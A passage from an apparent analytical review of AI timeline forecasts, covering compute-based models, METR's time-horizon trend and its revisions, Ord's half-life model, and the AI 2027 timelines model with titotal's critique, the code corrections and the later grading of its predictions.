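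Davidson also had to assume how quickly investment would rise. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) instead calculates how much a forward-looking economy would spend on AI given the expected returns.

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. He replaced the old growth rates with Epoch's measurements and cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. In the online version of the model, the new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Crox derived that requirement from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with anything from 1% to 10% plausible. More of the shift therefore came from a new judgement than from new data, although Astral Codex Ten presents it as the effect of the new growth rates. The requirement's larger effect is consistent with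 Davidson's own finding that it matters most.

### Newer evidence on compute and algorithms

The algorithmic rate may be higher than the 3.0x in these retrospectives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year. This estimate conflicts even more strongly with Cotra's 1.3x and the value Davidson took from her, and it moves the date earlier in both models.

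In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

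Cotra assumed growth in physical compute that would have taken GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to about 5 × 10^25 by 2026, so the new figure is compatible with that part of her forecast. It fits less well with the faster growth Epoch measured, which gives about 2 × 10^26. According to Kaplan, public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

We already know what these models can do, so if Anthropic built them with less compute than outsiders thought, either its algorithms are better than outsiders thought or such abilities require less effective compute. Both explanations make the forecast date earlier, and Kaplan's account favours better algorithms. Considered alone, a smaller training run makes the date later, because it means that developers are further from the compute the milestone requires.

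We can compare the size of these effects by assuming a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2026, the same target of twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and physical compute that grows 3.6x a year from now on.

| Algorithmic gain per year since 2020 | The run's worth in 2020 FLOP | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 5 × 10^26 | 12.4 years |
| 3x | 7 × 10^28 | 5.9 years |
| 6x | 5 × 10^30 | 3.2 years |

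If the run had used 10^27 FLOP, the waits would be only nine to eighteen months shorter. The choice of algorithmic rate changes them by nine years, because it affects both how much progress has already been made and how fast it continues. The compute requirement is still Cotra's, and a different one would change every row.

Physical compute may also grow more slowly than the table assumes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If training runs grow at that pace, the wait in the middle row lengthens from 5.9 years to 7.

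Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Part of the measured algorithmic gain may therefore exist only because compute was growing. If so, slower growth in compute would also reduce algorithmic gains. It is hard to separate the two using data from years in which both rose together.

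A constant rate also leaves out any acceleration caused by AI itself. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

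## Extending METR's time-horizon trend

Forecasts based on compute need a training requirement, which nobody has measured. A forecaster can do without one by extending a trend in what AI systems can already do. The best-known such trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The simplest version of this forecast has three parameters, as the uplift model does: today's time horizon, a doubling time and a threshold. It leaves out any feedback from AI to research.

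### How METR measures a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks.

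Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, this is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at one hour and β at 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AIs usually finish much faster than people do.

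The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), or about seven months.

Growth already looked faster in the most recent data. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025.

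### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The estimate for the whole period stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023.

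The revision came mainly from the new tasks, not from better AI. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, so shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131 brings the one-month horizon forward by about eight months.

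### How the trend did on new models

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour. The table compares later measurements with projections from that starting point under three doubling times.

| Model | Measured | 7 months | 4.3 months | 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
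| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.6 | 8.1 | 13.1 |

The seven-month column is an out-of-sample check, since METR published that trend in March 2025. Its predictions were too low every time, and by March 2026 they were too low by a factor of more than four. Measurement error in the starting value can't explain this. Starting from 106 minutes, the top of the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trend would reach 6.4 hours in March 2026. That is still below the interval for Mythos Preview, which Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* gives as 8.5 to 55 hours.

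The recent trend, which METR trusted less, predicted better. METR had suggested that time horizons might double every four months in 2024, and that pace gives a time horizon of 9.5 hours for March 2026. The shorter doubling times in the table had an advantage, because METR calculated the 4.3-month figure after seeing the first three models.

Later forecasts were also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to that median by February.

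But the latest points on the chart are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks. Even 7 hours is about twice what the seven-month trend predicted.

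METR replaced the suite in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a 40-hour working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That horizon is at the top of the range that looked plausible at the start of the year.

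We can't tell whether growth has slowed from the estimates of 16 hours in March and 40 in November, because the Mythos interval is so wide and the suite changed in between. The two estimates imply a doubling time of six months, which suggests a slowdown, but starting from the lower end of the Mythos interval gives 3.6 months.

### Projecting to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours as their milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. Forecasters disagree about which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, but for any threshold, the wait is the doubling time d multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, as in the uplift model. The dates below are for a 50% success rate.

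| Starting point | d = 7 months | d = 4.3 months | d = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, February 2025 | June 2029 | October 2027 | April 2027 |
| 8.5 hours, March 2026 | September 2028 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | March 2028 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
| 55 hours, March 2026 | February 2027 | October 2026 | September 2026 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | January 2028 | August 2027 | June 2027 |

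The choice of doubling time moves the projected date of a one-month horizon by more than two years if the extrapolation starts from the one-hour horizon, but by only seven months if it starts from the November measurement. The difference is smaller in the second case because the November measurement is two doublings short of a month.

Two of the dates have already passed. METR's November result was a time horizon of a week rather than a month, so a true horizon of 55 hours in March followed by fast doubling now looks unlikely.

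METR's 2025 projection had a central estimate of mid-2029 for the milestone, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounted for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. Kwa and colleagues said most of their uncertainty came from two factors it left out, future changes in the trend and the difference between their tasks and real work. They said the faster recent trend would put the milestone around 2027.

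### Ord's half-life and the choice of success rate

A 50% success rate is the easiest to measure, but it is too low for much of the work people would like to delegate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one rate into another. Suppose that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time that a task requires. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

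p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the AI's half-life. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a day-long task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days without a fatal mistake. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × log2(1/p), which is about a third of h at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. An AI that completes half of month-long tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 2.4 hours.

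Requiring a higher success rate delays the milestone by a fixed number of doublings. The table gives the extra wait after the 50% horizon reaches a given length.

| Success rate | Extra doublings | d = 7 months | d = 4.3 months | d = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 26 months | 21 months |
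| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 41 months | 33 months |

With a seven-month doubling time, requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% delays the milestone by more than three and a half years. Switching from the fastest doubling time in the previous table to the slowest delays it by less.

Ord found that his curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter, but he called the evidence merely suggestive. His curve fits less well at the 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies they should be about three times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

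Part of that gap comes from how METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, the headline number. An AI that does strictly better can therefore get a lower headline number. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

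Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord allows for this by noting that each task may have its own constant failure rate. Averaging over tasks then gives a curve that falls more slowly at long lengths. If the failure rates follow an exponential distribution, the average is exactly METR's formula with β = 1. The two curves can therefore be partly reconciled, but they still differ at high reliability. If METR's curve has an 80% horizon five times shorter than its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with 70 times in Ord's model. At a seven-month doubling time, this difference adds 11 months to the time needed to reach a given 99% horizon.

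Nobody can yet say which is closer. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. It defends using the 50% horizon by noting that, in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the choice of success rate should hardly affect the slope, although the delay shown in the table remains.

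Ord also noticed that people seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which should mean 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at recovering from their mistakes, but it could also be because the data mix people of different abilities.

### Criticisms of the task sample

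Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. On a small set of programming tasks from METR's own work, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a 167-hour horizon would correspond to 9 to 33 hours of work by an experienced employee.

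Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a seven-month doubling time, visual computer tasks would take three to four years to reach the current software horizon.

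Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the conversion, since the converted horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of those models.

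METR accepts that the level of any horizon is uncertain but defends its estimate of the trend's slope. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line is too high but its slope is unaffected. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace, and METR saw similar exponential trends in other domains. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on an unrelated benchmark, although language models estimated how long the tasks would take humans.

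*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, also supports METR on this point. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, an error of that size moves a projected date by about five months.

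The defence fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Kwa and colleagues found such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The doubling time there was about 70 days, half as long as on METR's own tasks, probably because the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. That would bias the slope in the opposite direction, because the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, which would lower the best models' horizons and make the doubling time too long. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap between the benchmark and real work isn't a constant factor, and the benchmark's slope doesn't apply to real work.

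Another objection is that a tenfold increase in horizon is much harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could account for some of the fast growth between GPT-4 and early 2025, when horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't account for the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

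### Extrapolating past the longest tasks

No task in the January 2026 suite takes more than 30 hours, so 167 hours is more than five times the longest one. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If the bias is greater for longer tasks, some of the acceleration in 2025 may not be real.

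Better data would take a lot of work to gather. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the existing human times took several researcher-years to collect, and that most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. METR notes that this also makes long time horizons hard to interpret. Month-long projects usually involve other people, and none of its earlier tasks did, so it is unclear whether an AI with a one-month horizon could work alone for a month or would need a manager's feedback.

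The November update partly addressed this by adding tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI most easily on work that a program can check, so the horizon may keep doubling while skills such as choosing a research direction lag behind.

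METR's strongest argument for extrapolating is that the exponential trend has held for time horizons from seconds to hours. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. However, this fit doesn't explain why the doubling time should stay fixed, and some forecasters assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Even a correct projection gives only the date when AI will reach a given horizon. METR notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a research speedup, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output on tasks of each length. Without those measurements, forecasters have to choose the coupling constant by judgement when they estimate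 how much an AI with a one-month horizon would speed up AI research.

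## The AI 2027 timelines model

The model behind *AI 2027* includes two effects that a plain extrapolation of time horizons leaves out. Each doubling may take less time than the last, and better AI may speed up the research that produces the next AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

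In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that does any coding task 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing power is enough to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer. This milestone is somewhat harder to reach than the Automated Coder.

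### The time-horizon extension model

The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend in the 80% time horizon until it reaches a required length.

| Input | Lifland's median | Jurkovic's median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | compromise between trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
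| 80% horizon required | 10 years | 1.5 months | judgement |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% | judgement and a few data points |
| Shortening of each doubling, if so | 10% | 10% | judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap | 4 months | 4 months | price trends, adjusted |
| Speed-up of software research at the milestone | 8.5x | 5.5x | judgement |

The horizons are measured in working time, about 160 hours to a month and 2,000 to a year. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He raised the requirement to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were not top experts. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

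The simulation first calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the requirement and adds the time for the AI to become fast and cheap. It then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. Software research starts at about 1.1 times its unassisted speed and accelerates towards the value in the last row. Half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, which AI does not speed up, so making software research 8.5 times as fast makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. Finally, the simulation subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released.

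Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. With Lifland's medians, these take 73 months if the doubling time stays fixed and 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Adding four months and applying the research speed-up as first coded gives dates of about July 2028 and December 2026. His published median was between them, in August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

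### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time to reach a horizon of about a month and separate estimates for what a benchmark leaves out, such as working in huge codebases or without tests that check the result. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for forecasters at the company FutureSearch. With the research speed-up included, the median dates were December 2028, 2027 and 2032. Without the speed-up, Lifland's median would have been four years later.

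### Why the superexponential rule gives a finite date

Let d be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take d, d(1 − α), d(1 − α)² and so on. If S is the time taken by the first n of them, then multiplying by (1 − α) and subtracting cancels everything except the first term and the one after the last:

S − (1 − α)S = d − d(1 − α)^n

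S = d(1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks to zero and S approaches d/α. With d at 4.5 months and α at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029.

This is the growth law of the 1960 population model with a weaker coupling. In the population model, each doubling of the population multiplied the growth rate by 2^ε. Here, the growth rate is multiplied by 1/0.9 with each doubling of the horizon, so ε is about 0.15. The table shows how the wait depends on α, before applying the research speed-up and the smaller adjustments.

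| Each doubling shorter by | Infinite horizon | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |
| 20% | 22.5 months | 20 months | 22 months |

The two forecasters' estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of more than 80. This difference changes the forecast date by 29 months if the doubling time is fixed, but by only about 8 months if growth is superexponential with an α of 10%. The date then depends heavily on α, for which the supplement gave no measurement.

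### The evidence for the curve

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique examined both the text and the code, and objected most to giving so much probability to one particular accelerating curve.

When titotal fitted the superexponential rule to METR's data, then only eleven points, the best fit had a doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the values Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. But a gentler curve, also with three parameters, fitted about equally well. By 2030 the first curve gives an infinite horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months. The choice of α was therefore reasonable given the rule, but the data could not justify the rule itself.

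To show how much freedom this leaves, titotal drew six different curves. Someone could defend each one by explaining away the points that don't fit, but titotal didn't endorse any of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* rule with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| fixed doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
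| gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| fixed doubling time at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two curves have since proved wrong. In November 2026, the best models had a 50% horizon of about a week, and their 80% horizons were shorter.

Lifland agreed that many curves fit and that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence for acceleration. He relied more on two conceptual arguments, and said he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. The first argument is that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second argument is that long tasks all draw on the same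 few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has these, extending its horizon from one month to two may require less progress than extending it from one day to two.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double at a steady pace until it passed 10 years and accelerate only afterwards, in which case the rule would give the wrong date for a superhuman coder. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration begins at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Compared with those estimates, the rule accelerated too strongly at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

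Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, which would make the trend more superexponential. titotal pointed out that shorter delays have the opposite effect. If older models were released longer after training, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and some of the apparent recent acceleration comes from the shorter delays. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

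### Dependence on the starting horizon

The starting horizon does not appear in d/α, so it does not affect the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because half of the simulations used a fixed or lengthening doubling time.

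Peter Johnson, another critic, compared starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours using only the superexponential simulations. The arrival dates hardly changed, which follows from the formula.

| Starting horizon | Wait for 10 years, α = 10% | Wait with fixed doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 44 months | 145 months |
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 4 hours | 33 months | 55 months |

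The starting horizons at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of almost a million. This difference changes the wait by 11 months under the rule and by more than seven years if the doubling time is fixed. The research speed-up shrinks these differences further.

Lifland first defended the results, then accepted that the model behaved unreasonably for very short starting horizons. He later replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. He ties the doubling time to what AI can already do, so an AI with a shorter horizon should have a longer doubling time. If we extend this rule backwards from a 15-minute horizon, an AI with a 15-millisecond horizon would have a doubling time of 24 months, and its horizon would become infinite after 20 years instead of 45 months.

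This answers the objection to the curve, but the forecast depends on the 15-minute horizon and the 4.5-month doubling time describing the same moment, and METR's data gave a good estimate of only the horizon. If the true doubling time was 7 months, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, two years later than forecast.

### Missing uncertainty

The April simulations drew most parameters from wide ranges but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and α at 10%. titotal objected to both choices, particularly α, because the result depends strongly on it.

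Lifland thought uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference, and the formula supports this. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes adds 4.5 months at a fixed doubling time and less than a month under the rule. In an update dated May 2025, he added uncertainty about α, which moved the median by only one month, but the range around a median can widen even if the median barely moves. Raising α from 5% to 20% shortens the wait for a 10-year horizon from 51 months to 22, so fixing α at one value made the superexponential dates look far more certain than they were.

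Johnson raised a related problem about the probability of superexponential growth. The faster growth in METR's recent data could come from AI already speeding up research, an effect the model includes separately. Using the same few data points as evidence for both superexponential growth and this speedup counts them twice.

### Where the text and the code differed

The discrepancy that mattered most was in the research speed-up. Lifland had meant the gain from AI, defined as the speed-up minus one, to grow by a constant factor, as in the three-parameter uplift model. The code instead made the speed-up itself grow by a constant factor. Halfway from 1.1x to 8.5x, the intended method gives 1.87x, but the code gave 3.06x. With Lifland's medians, the code shortened the total wait by about 48%, compared with 35% for the intended method.

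A backtest revealed the error. titotal ran the equation into the past and found a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI assistance was slowing research down. The horizons calculated for past years also fitted METR's data badly in the superexponential case, because the superexponential rule and the speed-up both accelerated the curve. Correcting the code fixed the impossible multipliers and greatly improved the superexponential fit, but made the exponential fit worse for the oldest models. Lifland acknowledged that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had run this check before publication.

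The critique also found several places where readers could get the wrong idea of what the model did:

- The "exponential" case accelerates in calendar time, because the research speed-up applies to it as well. The forecasters clarified the text.
- The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation uses dates that the forecasters entered by hand. They replied that the curve had informed those dates and that the text listed them separately. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and later dropped it.
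- A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons did not come from the model. Its caption gave an α of 15%, and it left out METR's two oldest models. The forecasters apologised and said they had meant it as an illustration. They later discovered that a coding error had also given it the wrong shape, with horizons in 2025 that were too high.

The May update moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the largest change in that update, 13 months, came from modelling the diminishing returns to software research more carefully. Fixing the research speed-up then moved the median about nine months later, to November 2029. Together, the corrections lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

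A 27-month shift is almost as long as the original wait from April 2025 to August 2027. But 30% is still a substantial probability, and the forecasters' main claim was that 2027 was plausible, so the correction weakens the case for the precise date much more than it weakens that claim. Even without a superexponential rule, Lifland's updated model gave more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

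titotal did not object to toy models as such, but to people making life decisions based on one that had neither strong theory nor a successful test behind it. The critique recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and argues that adding parameters makes a model worse when there are so few data.

The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what the profession will look like in ten years, even if they never think about AI. The forecasters therefore consider intuition combined with a model better than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects a real war to follow the script. Leaving out an effect such as AI's help with research would not remove the guesswork, because they would then have to adjust the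 result by intuition.

That is a good reason to build and publish such a model, but a weaker reason to rely on its median. Outsiders found the errors because they could read the code, and the project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding them. Lifland did not rely on the model's median himself. His overall median in April 2025 was 2030, because he expected unknown errors and omissions to make the model's dates too early. In August 2026, in an update from the AI Futures Project, he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate than his preferred model's date of December 2028. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected an even harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Events may therefore be closer to the original August 2027 date than to the corrected one, but that wouldn't show that the faulty speed-up was right.

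### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario with actual progress. They scored each quantity by its pace, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

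Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. In the scenario, scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%.

A note added in July raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. It had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the difference from February may come from grading a different set of predictions.

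The project converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. *AI 2027* has the Automated Coder arriving 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of that pace, it takes 28 months and arrives in August 2027. At 90% it arrives in March 2027, and at 65% in December 2027. This method assumes that real progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even as the scenario's progress accelerates.

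### What the grades test

The model's constants could be wrong even if the scenario were exactly on schedule, because the scenario was not a run of the model. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than Lifland's median in either model. Many of the graded quantities, such as OpenAI's valuation, are not directly connected to α or the required horizon. The least accurate prediction in the August grading was for a survey measure of public attention to AI, which is weak evidence of how fast AI improves.

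Time horizons are the most relevant of the graded quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run with the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The first figure supports the 4.5-month doubling time, at least for 2025. It provides almost no evidence about α, because the curves for different values of α had barely separated. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the research speed-up is left out, after ten months it is 70 minutes with a fixed doubling time and 78 minutes with an α of 10%. METR's measurements are much too uncertain to distinguish these. After three years, the two horizons are 64 hours and about five years.

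Forecasters can also misjudge how much AI speeds up research without missing any other near-term prediction, because the speed-up contributes little to progress while it is low. In the February grades, AI's effect on software research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting value. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, so the grade was arguably too harsh. Despite the error in the starting value, time horizons had stayed on schedule.

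By November the speed-up appeared to be ahead of schedule instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's latest estimate is right, AI is accelerating progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The required horizon will remain untested until someone builds a superhuman coder and measures its horizon.

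## The AI Futures Model

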